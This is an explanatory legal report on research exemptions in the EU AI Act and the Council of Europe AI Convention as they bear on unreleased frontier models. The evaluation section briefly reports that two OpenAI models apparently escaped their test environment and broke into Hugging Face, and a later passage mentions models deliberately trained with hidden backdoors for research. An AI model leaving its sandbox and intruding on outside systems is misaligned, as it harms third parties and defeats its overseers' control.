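# Research and development exemptions in AI law and unreleased frontier models

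## When the duties in AI laws begin

Research and development exemptions in AI law free work on an AI model from a law's duties while that work is still research, or until the developer releases the result. The European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), both contain such exemptions. They matter most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at a given time, because the companies that build these models also test them and use them in-house before customers get access, when the law's duties may not yet apply.

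The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, binds companies directly in every member state without the need for a national statute. The Convention is a treaty that binds the parties that ratify it, and it affects companies only through the laws that implement it. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. An exemption in the AI Act therefore relieves a company of a duty, whereas an exemption in the Convention relieves a government of an obligation to regulate but leaves it free to do so.

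### The life of a frontier model

At the planning stage, the developer has a design, data and a reservation on a large number of chips, but no usable model. Because the chips are reserved before training, the developer can estimate in advance how much computation the training will take. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act, therefore call for this estimate before the main training run starts.

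That main run is pre-training, in which the model learns general abilities from a very large body of text, code, images and other data. During this period, the model exists as a series of snapshots of its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Only the developer's own engineers can load a snapshot and try it.

In post-training, engineers train the raw model further on worked examples and scored tasks until it follows instructions, writes working programs and operates software tools. The model already takes actions at this stage, though normally inside practice environments that the developer has closed off.

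Evaluation overlaps with post-training. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities. To do this, they may give it tools and switch off safeguards that the released version will have. Such tests can affect third parties. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that two of its models had gone beyond their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

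Internal use can start before the tests end, while the public has no access to the model. Employees use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its successor.

Releasing a model gives people outside the developer access to it. They may use it in an app, download its weights, or use an application programming interface (API) to send requests from their own software to the model on the developer's computers. Developers often give a few selected customers access first.

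Companies update models after release, and some updates are large enough that the company sells the result under a new name. The new name does not determine whether the result is legally a new model. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, and treats everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model, before and after release. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

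### Models, systems and the events that trigger duties

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A model is a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds what a person needs to use it, such as a chat window. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission applies the same distinction to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. It says an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface.

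Three further terms decide who owes a duty and from when. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the legal definitions.

A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. If a Californian company trains a language model and sells access to it in Europe under its own brand, that company is the model's provider, and an employer in Lyon that buys licences for its staff is not.

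Placing on the market means first making a model or system available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. For example, a Californian company places its model on the market the day it opens its API to customers in Spain, even if the first month is free.

Putting into service means supplying a system for first use in the EU, for its intended purpose, either by a deployer (an organisation that uses it under its own authority) or by the provider itself. For example, if a bank in Milan builds a system that sorts loan applications, it puts the system into service when its own staff start using it, even though it hasn't sold the system to anyone.

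The definition of "putting into service" covers systems but not models, so the relevant event for a model is "placing on the market". Read plainly, that term does not clearly cover a developer that keeps its best model in-house. The European Commission nevertheless treats some internal use as placing on the market, at least where the model is essential to a service for customers in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

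### Why EU product law starts at the market

These terms come from EU law on ordinary products, such as machinery, lifts and medical devices. The European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), the standard manual on that body of law, traces the approach to differences between member states' technical rules, which kept out one another's goods. In the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, the Court of Justice established that a product lawfully on sale in one member state should in principle move freely to the others. In 1985 the Council of Ministers adopted the "New Approach", under which EU legislation would set only the essential requirements and a product that met them could be sold anywhere in the Union.

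Rules of this sort naturally begin at market entry, since a product that never leaves the factory meets no trade barrier. In the Blue Guide, the European Commission calls placing on the market "the most decisive point in time" for applying the legislation. Placement requires a finished product and an offer or agreement between at least two parties. It does not occur when a manufacturer makes something for its own use (unless the particular law covers own use), holds it in stock, or hands over pre-production units for testing.

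The law still affects development, because by the time a product is placed on the market the manufacturer must already have designed it to meet the requirements, assessed its risks and compiled the technical file. But a manufacturer who finds and repairs a defect before sale has broken no product rule.

For some goods, such as lifts and machinery, duties can also begin when the product is put into service. If an employer gives a machine to its workers, that happens when they first use it. The AI Act has the same rule for AI systems. Even in ordinary product law, what counts as own use is unsettled. The law firm Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) points to an example in the latest Blue Guide suggesting that a manufacturer places products on the market when it supplies them to its own employees, which appears to conflict with the Guide's own-use rule.

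Frontier models fit this scheme poorly in two ways. First, a developer goes on training a model after release, whereas a manufacturer finishes a lift before selling it. Product law already covers software updates, which it treats as maintenance unless they change the product's intended function or raise its risks in ways the first assessment did not foresee. The harder problem is harm before the sale. A prototype lift endangers the people in the test hall, but a model under test can reach a stranger's computer if it finds a network connection.

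The AI Act still has a trade purpose. Its aim, according to the first recital in the Council of the EU's text, is to improve the internal market through uniform rules for the development, marketing and use of AI systems. Recitals explain a law but create no duties of their own. Article 1, which sets out what the Act contains, omits the word "development". In the consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, the article lists rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and for placing general-purpose models on the market.

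### The duties on providers of general-purpose models

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for models. It sorted AI by use, so a tool for screening job applicants would face strict rules and a spam filter almost none. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recounts how it became clear that this left a gap, because one general-purpose model could be used in thousands of applications and no single use captured its risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigned for model rules from 2021, so this is a participant's account. Negotiators agreed on separate duties for models in December 2023.

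A general-purpose AI model, in the Act's sense, can competently perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems. As a rule of thumb the European Commission looks for more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training, together with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Every provider of such a model must

- keep technical documentation, including on how it developed the model, and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, on request;
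- give the companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training content.

Providers of free, open-source models owe only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. A provider may contest the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Safeguards are not grounds for contesting it, because in the Commission's view they reduce the risk without changing the classification.

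The European Commission lists four more duties for providers of these models. A provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. In addition, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, which the provider may know before training starts. Providers can show compliance through the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025. According to Uuk, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

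### Dates, powers and fines

The Act took effect in steps, and the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in 2026, changed the dates of some later steps. The dates below combine the European Commission's original schedule with the changes that 高 reports.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first prohibited practices |
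| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or explicit content without consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
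| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The European Commission has a broad idea of what counts as one model, so it accepts that the 2027 deadline can apply to some later versions of older models. For example, a version released in late 2026 can still get the extra time if it descends from a pre-training run whose first product went on sale before August 2025.

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the duties applied to providers, but the Commission could not enforce them. It can now demand information (Article 91), obtain access to a model to evaluate it (Article 92), order corrective measures up to withdrawal from the market (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The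 percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover would face up to €600 million. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that refusing a request for information can by itself bring a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its capacity to check the answers is modest. In July the whole AI Office had just over 125 employees, 36 of them in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement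 starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also relies on people inside the companies, who can report violations through a confidential channel it has opened (European Commission, 2026, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

### The usual reasons for exempting research

The AI Act and the Convention both exempt research explicitly, instead of relying only on duties starting at market entry. The AI Act excludes work done solely for scientific research and, separately, development before release. The Convention's exemption has different conditions. Legislators usually defend such exemptions as protecting innovation and the freedom of science, both of which appear in recital 25 of the AI Act. They also argue that most experiments never become products, so compliance work at that stage would take up researchers' time without protecting any user.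 Supporters add that developers find faults by testing, and that rules which slow testing could make the released product less safe.

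## The research exemption in the Council of Europe Convention

Article 3 of the Convention sets out what the treaty covers. Its third paragraph exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Rotenberg (2025) reproduces the treaty with an introduction in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Rotenberg heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human-rights advocates, and helped draft the treaty.

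The main guide to the treaty's wording is the Explanatory Report, which the Council of Europe (2024) issued with it. By its own terms the report is not an authoritative interpretation, but lawyers have few other sources because the states' negotiating positions remain confidential, as the legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) notes in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Stoyanova accepts the report as an aid to interpretation under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, because the committee that negotiated the treaty wrote the report at the same time.

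### The wording of Article 3(3)

The Convention exempts "research and development activities" but does not define the phrase. It does not require a scientific purpose, so a company developing a commercial product can rely on the exemption as much as a university can.

The activities must concern AI systems, which the Convention defines, following the OECD, as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Unlike the AI Act, the Convention has no separate category for models. A partly trained model that engineers can already prompt probably counts as a system, because it turns inputs into outputs. Training is certainly part of the "lifecycle" that the treaty covers, since the Explanatory Report's examples of lifecycle activities include data collection, model building and fine-tuning. Without Article 3(3), a government that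 joined the treaty would have to address human rights risks from the training stage onwards.

The exemption covers research on a system only while the system is "not yet made available for use". Further training of a released model is therefore exempt only if it produces a different system, and the Convention has no rule for telling an updated system from a new one.

Even before release, the exemption does not cover tests or "similar activities" that developers carry out "in such a way that they have the potential to interfere" with rights. Whether a test is exempt therefore depends on how the developer runs it, not only on how capable the system is. If a company is building software that ranks job applicants, a trial on invented CVs would be exempt, but a trial that helped decide which real applicants got an interview would not. Similarly, a frontier model might be exempt while its developer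 tests it on a sealed network but lose the exemption when the developer connects it to the internet. The Convention does not define "similar activities", but a pilot with a few outside users and training in which the model acts on live websites are obvious candidates.

The phrase "potential to interfere" also appears in Article 3(1), where it limits the scope of the whole Convention. Harmless research on a harmless system would therefore fall outside the treaty even without the research exemption. The exemption matters for careful work on systems that could later threaten rights, and for steps other than testing that might threaten rights immediately, such as gathering personal data for training.

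### What still applies to exempt research

According to the Explanatory Report, exempt research should still comply with human rights law, domestic law, and recognised ethical and professional standards for science. Requiring compliance with the law adds no new duty, because a laboratory must obey data-protection and computer-crime law whether or not the Convention applies. The expectation that research meet ethical and professional standards has no legal force of its own, since it appears only in the report.

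The drafters also wrote that systems made available as a result of exempt research would "in principle" have to comply with the Convention, "including in regard to their design and development". So a developer that plans a release has a reason to follow the treaty's principles from the start. For example, if a company trained a model on unlawfully collected medical records, the exemption would not protect the released product from scrutiny over those records. The model would not face this scrutiny if the company never made it available.

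Article 3(3) applies "without prejudice to" Articles 13 and 25(2), so those two provisions cover research even when the rest of the treaty does not. Article 13 calls on governments to enable controlled environments, often called regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can build and test AI systems under official supervision. The aim is to encourage innovation while avoiding harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments can decide whether a sandbox is appropriate, and developers do not have to use one.

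Under Article 25(2), governments are to tell one another about risks, and about significant good or bad effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including those that arise in research. If a laboratory in one country found that an unreleased model could manipulate voters, its government would have reason to warn the others. But the government might not know about the finding, because Article 25(2) doesn't require laboratories to report anything to it.

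### How the drafters arrived at the clause

The first draft did not exempt research. Article 5 of the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2022) required governments to ensure that "any research, design, development and application" of AI was compatible with the core values of democratic societies. The draft excluded only national defence.

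In January 2023 the committee's chair proposed a new version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). It no longer listed research among the regulated activities, but it still covered systems throughout their lifecycle and exempted only defence. Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group with observer status at the talks, welcomed that breadth in *First thoughts on the revised zero draft of the Council of Europe’s* (2023). It thought that a common framework for design, development and application could "radically drive up protections on human rights".

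The exemption first appeared in public in July 2023, in the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023). An asterisk marked it as a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The exemption excluded research and development from the convention unless someone "tested or otherwise used" the systems in ways that could interfere with rights. The same draft required governments to provide supervised environments for testing AI in research and innovation.

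By December the negotiators had still not agreed. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) recorded the state of the text after the second of three readings. For the scope article, the Council of Europe (2023) printed three options side by side:

- Option A kept the July wording.
- Option B widened the exception, so that research would be covered if the way anyone designed, developed, used or decommissioned a system could interfere with rights. Brackets around "and development" showed that the negotiators had not settled whether to exempt development at all.
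- Option C dropped the exemption and provided instead that nothing in the Convention would prevent research and development that complied with a country's own law.

An alternative to the exemption in option B would have expressly included research in the treaty's scope. Meanwhile, the duty to provide supervised testing had weakened, and some of the bracketed wordings only encouraged governments to offer it.

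None of these drafts contains the words "not yet made available for use". Negotiators added them during the last round of talks, before the committee adopted the final draft in March 2024. In the same round, they replaced "otherwise used" with "similar activities".

| Text | Research and development | Private companies |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered expressly | Covered, with additional requirements for the public sector |
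| January 2023 | No exemption | Covered, with a separate chapter of duties for public authorities |
| July 2023 | Exempt unless testing or other use could interfere with rights | No separate rule |
| December 2023 | Three options, and a proposal to cover research | Several options, some with weaker duties for companies |
| Final text, 2024 | Exempt before the system is available for use, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with rights | Each government chooses how to address the risks |

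Because the talks were confidential, outsiders don't know which states wanted the exemption. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents in 2025 and learned that they are not public. The civil-liberties group Statewatch had published some governments' comments on the 2022 draft, but those predate the exemption. In early 2023 the chair, Thomas Schneider, called leaks of delegations' positions unacceptable, arguing that negotiators need to speak without being quoted.

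Civil society groups complained about the process as well as the text. According to the Explanatory Report, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. Stoyanova cites a civil society statement and press coverage according to which the involvement of states such as the United States weakened the safeguards and shut non-governmental organisations out of the drafting. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions also raised concerns about the finished draft. Stoyanova compares the drafts and finds that the level of protection fell, mainly because the final text regulates companies only indirectly. But in Stoyanova's view, general wording does not necessarily make the remaining obligations weak, since human rights law can give them content.

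### Whether a developer's own staff count as users

The Explanatory Report does not settle whether giving employees access to an unreleased model makes it "available for use". If it does, the exemption ends on the day employees get access. If only access for outsiders counts, a company could use the model in-house indefinitely and still call its work exempt.

The drafters' list of lifecycle activities gives some support to the narrower reading. They list "supply/making the systems available for use" as one stage, and a company does not normally supply something to itself. Deployment and operation are separate stages later in the list. But that order can also support the opposite view, because a company that has deployed a model among its staff has presumably made it available to them first. The drafters also warned that the stages need not occur in that order.

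The ordinary meaning of "available for use" favours the broader reading. An engineer who can open a model and give it work has a model available for use. The Convention doesn't contain the phrases "available to the public" or "placed on the market", and the drafters said that it doesn't expressly regulate the market aspects of AI. They intended the lifecycle to include every activity from design to retirement, "no matter which actor is involved". A human rights treaty also has less reason than a product law to apply only once a system is sold, since an employer can violate a worker's privacy with software it never sells.

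The drafting history could support either side. Under the July 2023 wording, in-house use that could interfere with rights would plainly have ended the exemption, because "otherwise used" included any use. The negotiators may have removed those words to give developers more freedom, or because they thought the words were unnecessary once the exemption was limited to systems not yet available for use.

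The broader reading fits the Convention's text and purpose better, but no court or treaty body has ruled on it. On either reading, the exemption does not apply when a company uses an unreleased model to sort job applications or answer customers' letters, because that is not research and development. The uncertainty is greatest when a company uses a model to write code and run experiments for the model's successor. That work is research on a system that nobody can use yet, but the company does it with a model its staff already use every day.

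### Who judges a test's potential to interfere

The Convention does not specify who decides whether a test could interfere with rights. In discussing the treaty's general approach to risk, the Explanatory Report leaves the assessment of risks and potential impacts to each party (a state or organisation that has joined the treaty). If the same applies to Article 3(3), a laboratory cannot decide the question by judging its own test safe, and two governments may reach different conclusions about similar tests.

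In practice the laboratory will usually be the first to judge whether a test could interfere with rights, because it knows about the test before any official does. The Convention doesn't solve this problem. As Rotenberg summarises, parties must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks. But this duty covers only activities within the treaty's scope, and a test of an unreleased system is within scope only if it could interfere with rights. Someone must therefore assess the test to know whether the duty to assess applies. A government could avoid this circularity by requiring developers to give notice of certain kinds of test, such as those in which a model has internet access, but Article 3(3) does not oblige it to.

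It is also unclear how likely the interference must be. The word "potential" suggests a low threshold and does not require actual harm, so a reckless test would be covered even if it caused none. Article 1(2) ties the measures a government takes to the severity and probability of harm, so a test with only a remote risk could fall within the treaty but require very little regulation.

Several bodies could eventually clarify these points. Each party must have an independent oversight mechanism, and a Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will monitor how the treaty is working. The European Court of Human Rights might also use the Convention when it interprets the older European Convention on Human Rights. Stoyanova cites a prediction of this by another scholar, Ziller, and adds that the court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties.

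### Why the treaty binds laboratories only indirectly

Under Article 3(1)(a), governments must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A laboratory that builds a system under contract for a ministry falls under this provision for that work, as does a government institute that tests a company's unreleased model. If the institute's tests could interfere with rights, the research exemption would not apply to them.

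Other private companies come under Article 3(1)(b), which requires each government to "address risks and impacts" from these companies' activities in keeping with the treaty's purpose. A government can either apply the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI to the companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

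Norway declared that it would apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The two choices may differ less than they seem. The drafters accepted in the Explanatory Report that a government need not pass new legislation and may use administrative or even voluntary measures. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish the options clearly, but argues that under either one governments have a positive obligation to regulate companies, including by preventing harm.

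If a frontier laboratory's test could plainly interfere with human rights, the government concerned would have to address the risk. It might do so through a statute, or through a code of conduct that the company could decline to sign.

### National security and defence

Two further exemptions could cover frontier models whatever their stage of development. Under Article 3(2), a government does not have to apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public agency or a company carries them out. The activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit.

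The security exemption depends on the purpose of the activity. According to the Explanatory Report, the treaty still covers "dual use" systems, which have both security and other uses, insofar as they serve other purposes. If an intelligence agency and a company test a model's ability to break into foreign networks, the government need not apply the treaty to that work. The company's development of the same model for ordinary customers remains subject to Article 3(1)(b) and the research exemption. The treaty also covers ordinary police work, as long as national security is not at stake.

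### How the EU plans to apply the treaty

The EU chose to apply the Convention's principles to private companies, and to do so through the AI Act. Its declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, a list that omits development. It adds that other EU law may contribute. The Council of the EU had taken the same approach when it authorised signature in August 2024, in a decision, quoted by Stoyanova, that the EU would implement the Convention "exclusively through" the AI Act and other relevant EU law.

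Within the EU, the treaty's effect on research depends largely on the AI Act, which has its own exclusions for scientific research and for development before release. These do not match Article 3(3). Whether the Convention covers a test before release depends mainly on whether the test could interfere with rights. A test that could do so might still fall within one of the AI Act's exclusions. The EU would then be expected under the treaty to address the risk, but the AI Act, which it chose for that purpose, would impose no duty on the developer.

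The EU could answer that other legislation covers what the AI Act excludes. For example, data-protection law applies to a test on real people's records. The EU could also point to the flexible wording of Article 3(1)(b), which requires it to address risks but does not prescribe how. A critic could reply that the declaration lists only some company activities, while Article 3(1)(b) refers to the whole lifecycle. The EU would then still have to show how it deals with risky development, especially when the harm does not involve personal data.

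### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

The Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The Treaty Database list, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, shows one ratification, by the EU, and no date of entry into force. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the treaty then still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

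Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Some authors give higher figures because they count the EU's 27 member states individually, as Rotenberg did in January 2025 to reach 37. The signatories listed in the Treaty Database are the EU, fifteen Council of Europe members (including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine) and five non-member countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

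The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but the register shows no American ratification or declaration on private companies. Rotenberg quotes the State Department praising the treaty as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments".

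## The AI Act's exclusion for scientific research

Under Article 2(6), the AI Act does not apply to an AI system or model, or to its output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which someone specifically built it and put it into service. If a frontier model qualified, its developer would not have to evaluate it, report incidents or notify the Commission, regardless of the model's capabilities.

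The Convention's research exemption ends when a system becomes available for use, and it does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights. Article 2(6) has neither limit, but it depends on a scientific purpose, which the Convention does not require.

Article 2(6) concerns finished systems that people use to do research, as Pistillo explains in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act. The AI Act's other research clause, Article 2(8), excludes work on a model or system before its release.

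### The wording of Article 2(6)

According to *Artificial intelligence applied to university research and Investigation*, the University of Girona's guide for its researchers, the exclusion covers only AI systems developed and used solely for research, so tools already on the market do not qualify. A commercial chatbot, for example, remains subject to the Act when a historian uses it to transcribe old letters for research. Under *Recital 25* of the EU AI Act, "any other AI system" used for research should likewise remain subject to the Act.

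Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", which leaves it unclear whether the exclusion applies when only one of the two is built specifically for research. Suppose a company takes the general-purpose model it sells to customers and adds tools that only its own scientists use. Pistillo suggests that the resulting system might qualify on its own, although another chapter of the same commentary takes a different view. Even if the system did qualify, the company would gain little, because the duties for general-purpose models would still apply to the model inside it.

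The Act defines "put into service" only for systems, so the phrase fits models badly. Wernick and Meding (2026), of the University of Tübingen, rely on this phrase to read the exclusion as covering use within a research group or by a direct collaborator, but not release to the public. They presented their paper, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

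A system with a second purpose besides research does not qualify for the exclusion. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* argues that research must have been the sole purpose both when the developers built the system and when they put it into service. It also notes that goals change during a project and that original intentions are hard to prove. Read literally, Article 2(6) might allow a later switch to commercial use, because a system is put into service when it is first used. That reading would make the exclusion easy to exploit, and a court would probably treat the commercial use as putting the system into service again, for a different purpose.

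The words "including their output" are probably there because the Act can apply to a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Without these words, an American laboratory's research system might come under the Act if a colleague in Vienna used its predictions.

A company might also argue that "output" includes a new AI model that its research system designed. The Act's examples of output are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, which suggest a narrower meaning. Even if a model could be an output, Recital 25 requires a system that results from product-oriented research to comply with the Act once it is placed on the market or first used, so a company could not exempt its next commercial model by having a research system write the training code.

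Recital 109, which deals with providers of general-purpose models, is worded more loosely. It exempts people who "develop or use models for" scientific research. It does not require science to be the sole purpose, and the word "or" suggests that scientific use alone would be enough. A company might then claim the exemption for a commercial model because its researchers also use it for science. Pistillo rejects this reading, citing Court of Justice judgments that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Wernick and Meding also accept that recitals are not binding, but they give this one more weight, as one of several signs that general-purpose models have their own research exceptions.

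### How negotiators added the research exclusions

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no research exclusion. According to Wernick and Meding, the Commission had not reviewed the effects on academic research, and scholars criticised the early drafts for this gap. The critics they cite include Smuha and colleagues (2021), who responded to the proposal, and Bogucki and colleagues (2022).

National governments were the first to change the text. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, circulated a compromise version that excluded research. The Council's negotiating position of December 2022 had two research exclusions. One, for systems built and used solely for scientific research, was almost identical to today's Article 2(6). The other covered any research and development activity on AI systems.

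The European Parliament's position of June 2023 excluded from the AI Act research, testing and development done before a system reached the market or was first used. This work had to respect fundamental rights, and the exclusion did not cover tests in real-world conditions.

The final Act combines the two positions. Article 2(6) follows the Council's text. Article 2(8) resembles the Parliament's and keeps its exception for real-world tests, but requires compliance with applicable EU law instead of naming fundamental rights. Negotiators also added "AI models" to both clauses. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament had themselves introduced the chapter on general-purpose models. This late addition probably explains why Article 2(6) refers to putting models into service.

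Some scholars worried that the exclusion would help companies too much. Colonna, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argued in 2023 that the drafters had not recognised how many public and private bodies now take part in a single research project. Aalborg University's seminar notice *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023) summarises the paper. The paper's title raises the possibility of "regulatory arbitrage", in which companies arrange their work to fall outside the law.

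### Whether work on more capable models counts as scientific

The Act does not define scientific research and development. The best clue to its meaning is Recital 25, which treats "product-oriented research" separately. The Act exempts such research only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. This separate category would be unnecessary if all research counted as scientific.

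A frontier company has some grounds for calling its work science, since its staff test hypotheses, run controlled experiments and publish some of the results. But the company also expects to sell access to the resulting models. Pistillo also raises the possibility that "scientific research and development" refers to scientific projects more broadly, and not to research on AI itself. On that reading, the exclusion could cover a system for studying proteins but not one for improving language models.

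#### The comparison with chemicals law

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which exempts scientific research from some duties and treats product-oriented research separately. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency says conditions are controlled if the laboratory has measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as allowing only qualified staff to handle the substance.

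Product-oriented research, by contrast, is "any scientific development related to product development" or the further development of a substance. The agency's examples include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant. This definition also contains the word "scientific", so a company could not satisfy REACH merely by showing that it used rigorous methods.

Pistillo derives two tests from these definitions, scale and purpose. Scientific research on AI would take place under controlled conditions at laboratory scale. It would not aim to improve a company's products, model capabilities or training process.

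A small model for interpretability research passes both tests. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their answers. In one of Pistillo's examples, OpenAI trained language models similar in design to its outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero, which made the remaining computations easier to trace. If OpenAI built these models for this study and used them for nothing else, they would meet every condition of Article 2(6). But the exclusion would make little practical difference, because models that small would probably fall below the Commission's rule of thumb of 10^23 training operations, and their developer would owe none of the duties for general-purpose models anyway.

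Pistillo also counts "model organisms" as scientific. These are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden backdoor, to study it. If researchers make one by further training a commercial model, the Commission's guidelines suggest that the result is legally still the same model. The company might then struggle to show that it developed the faulty version "specifically" for science, a problem that the REACH tests do not address.

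A system built to automate AI research would propose changes to the next model's training, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors. Such a system would fail the scale test. It would also fail the purpose test if it were meant to produce better models for sale.

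According to a company statement that Pistillo quotes, Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve has already made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models it runs on. Pistillo treats similar work, such as finding ways to use graphics processors more fully, as product-oriented.

The comparison with REACH has limits, as Pistillo acknowledges. The AI Act has no equivalent of REACH's one-tonne limit, and pure science can be done on an enormous scale. About 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. REACH's requirement of controlled conditions is easier to apply to AI, since an accident in a closed experiment harms fewer people. On this approach, a research agent with open access to the internet would be a poor candidate for the exclusion, even if its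 purpose were purely scientific.

A test based on purpose is also difficult to apply, because basic research often ends up in products. Pistillo imagines an AI system that devises and tests a new learning method, which the system's developer later adopts for its next generation of models. When the experiment begins, it may be unclear whether the result will have commercial value.

#### The comparison with data-protection law

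The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a wider definition. Its Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research that includes technological development and demonstration, applied research and privately funded research. Pistillo notes that other scholars have compared the GDPR with the AI Act, particularly Finck in *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025). Under the GDPR's definition, the small interpretability model is clearly scientific, and the system that automates AI research arguably is too, because it is a form of technological development.

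But a broad definition has more serious consequences in the AI Act than in the GDPR. The GDPR still applies to research on personal data. It lets scientists reuse data for purposes it would otherwise restrict, but requires safeguards such as strict anonymisation. *Balancing Innovation and Regulation* (Bizzaro and Napolitano, 2025) argues that these safeguards have often become bureaucratic hurdles. Article 2(6) of the AI Act removes all the Act's duties without requiring any safeguards. Recital 159 of the GDPR also counts technological development as scientific research, whereas Recital 25 of the AI Act treats product-oriented work separately.

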